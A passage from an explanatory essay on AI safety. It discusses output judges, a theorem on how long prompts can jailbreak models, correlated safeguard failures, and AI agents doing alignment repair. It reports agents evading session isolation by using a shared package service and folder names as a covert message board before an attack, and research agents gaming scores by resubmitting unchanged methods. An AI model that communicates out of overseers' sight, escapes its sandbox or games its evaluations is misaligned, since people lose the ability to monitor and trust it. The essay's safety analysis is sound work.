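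They also describe a simpler construction, in which ordinary software runs J on each output before it leaves the system and sends a safe default if J rejects it. For example, a network might output a confidence score for whether a picture shows a cat, which should lie between 0 and 1. The software replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, so no out-of-range value can leave the system. The guarantee holds for every network that finishes its computation.

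An agent may never finish, because it calls its model repeatedly. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. It suggests allowing only about 32 final states, so that experts can examine each one. Another option is to give the agent a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward it could get. The paper acknowledges that this would limit what the agent can do over long periods.

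In practice, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than whether a model stops, since companies already cut off their models after a fixed amount of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one, even though the question is decidable in principle. Verifying simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Katz and colleagues proved this, but they also verified their aircraft networks, because most of the properties they needed weren't as hard to check as the worst case.

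*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that impossibility results for perfect safety generally also apply to systems that may fail at some small rate. They can't apply to every kind of failure rate. As with the self-driving car, enough trials without a failure can show that the average failure rate is probably below a given level, however complicated the system is inside. Such trials don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses, so the impossibility arguments apply mainly to worst cases.

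### Would a useful system fit the restriction?

Whether a restricted system is useful depends on whether anyone can write its judge, J. For the town's batteries, J checks the load on a cable against a 500-kilowatt limit, and the scheduler remains useful. For Ana's email assistant, J can check the recipients but not whether the summary is true.

A coding system with a proof checker as J might fit better than either, but most software lacks the specification that a proof needs.

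For a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, J would probably have to be another trained model. The guarantee would then be only that every answer has passed a check by a model that attackers can sometimes fool.

Rust's compiler rejects some correct programs, but programmers can tolerate this because they can usually write another version that passes. An equally strict check on medical advice might leave a patient with no acceptable answer to an urgent question. A general assistant as a whole therefore doesn't seem to fit within the restriction, although parts of it do, such as its power to send messages or spend money.

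### Prompts that can elicit any behaviour

As Großmann summarises it, Wolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that still has a nonzero probability after training. The result holds within their theoretical framework, which treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each sentence of the prompt changes the relative weight of the two.

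Suppose the bad part starts with a weight α of one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part are

α/(1 − α) × 10^n

Six sentences make the odds about even, and eight make them 100 to 1. If further training reduces α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences, so within this framework the improvement adds little protection.

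The result's first assumption is that α never reaches zero. This is realistic, because language models normally compute probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, and training changes the formula's inputs but not the formula itself. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the limits of training that keeps every output possible in this way. But a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. A model that has never learned a fact might print it by chance, and the easiest prompt for getting the fact out might be one that already contains it.

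The second assumption is that the attacker can keep finding sentences that favour the bad part. Training could make a model respond more cautiously as a prompt gets longer and stranger, and limiting prompt length would also limit n. Real models needn't behave like a fixed mixture, so the calculation above shows how the theorem works but doesn't predict how long a real jailbreak must be.

The third is that whatever the model produces takes effect. If ordinary software lets the agent's email tool send messages only to Dana, the tool has zero chance of emailing an outsider, whatever the prompt, as long as the software works. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't count against checks on actions.

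Filters meant to recognise harmful prompts have theoretical limits. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues that some specially constructed models accept harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. A rule about recipients avoids this difficulty because applying it doesn't require understanding the prompt.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers who can't rule out a failure can use defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why this is attractive. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a risk of 1 in 100, while ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent. If all ten fail under the same conditions, the risk is 1 in 10, the same as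 with only one of them.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Suppose some condition defeats all of them at once with probability c, and otherwise each fails independently with probability q. The chance that all n fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c = 0.001, q = 0.1 and n = 10, the result is almost exactly 0.001. That is ten million times the risk for fully independent safeguards, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it. Yudkowsky's engineer has this problem if he protects the password file with seven hidden keys, because an attacker who can read the whole disk gets all of them.

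OpenAI's agents found a shared weakness of this kind before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in separate test sessions, but every session could reach the same service for installing software packages. Lu and Bengio recount that the agents used this service as a message board. Heavy activity later stopped the service from working, and OpenAI's rebuild erased the messages. The agents then made a new board by writing messages in folder names.

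Dung and Mai examine which of seven conditions might cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three share five of the seven failure conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it.

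Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers adjust the internal features linked to a behaviour. By Dung and Mai's analysis, the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. But when they wrote, nobody had built debate into a leading language model.

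These are judgements about hypothetical conditions, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, a method in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Its table lists the method as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but its text says the method may be prone to both.

Still, the analysis gives developers a good reason to include at least one safeguard that works by construction. A permission check in ordinary software doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on how well people can judge its answers, so it should keep working under most of the conditions that defeat training. The two strategies are compatible, since Yudkowsky also accepts extra layers as long as they back up one defence that should hold by itself. Under the formula above, adding a different kind of safeguard can reduce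 the risk more than adding several of the same kind.

### Automated repair

The other alternative is to make repair so cheap that developers no longer need to exclude failures by design. Chen and colleagues tested this by having AI agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, do alignment research. For each of ten failures they chose a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The work then went as follows:

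1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on the failure.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up and tried it on the model for about half an hour on one chip.
3. A monitor read the code first and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five safety tests and shared the results among the agents. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
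5. The researchers then tried leading methods on a safety test the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a model that starts at 0.4 on a test with a maximum of 1 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores √(0.5 × 0.1), or 22%. If it makes no progress on one of the tests, its whole score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by solving one test and neglecting the rest.

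For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the simulated conversations improved in nearly every case.

The agents also did better than people, although the comparison wasn't even. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures, but they couldn't test and revise it. The agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 in model fees over that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one person. The agents' best result also came from roughly 150 attempts, so part of its lead is probably luck.

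These fixes are mitigations that make a whole category of failure less common without removing it. Each did more than repair a single instance, since a patch for one jailbreak wouldn't be expected to help on an unseen test, and when the agents optimised for only one test, their methods didn't generalise. But in two of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. If a model gave in to users 60% of the time, closing 29% of the gap would still leave it giving in about 43% of the time.

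Even a perfect score would cover only the inputs in the tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to show what a system can't be made to do, so the 0.1% of cases a model fails matter more than the 99.9% it passes. Chen and colleagues didn't have anyone design attacks against the finished methods, and didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

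Patient repair can still bring the number of flaws very close to zero. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs the agency about $30 million a year. It has about 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or 4 in total. Ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 per thousand lines, which would be at least 6,000 in a program that size. But NASA's program stays largely the same from year to year, while AI developers keep replacing their models. Automated repair could make up for that difference if developers can rerun it on every new model.

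An early trial suggests that they might. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of conversation, so the score doesn't come from an independent test. Two of the study's three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes both models.

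Automated repair works only on failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to be too new or too rare to have a test, and others to appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. The AI agents doing the research can also cheat. The study confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

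These safeguards also share a weakness of the kind Dung and Mai describe. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three.
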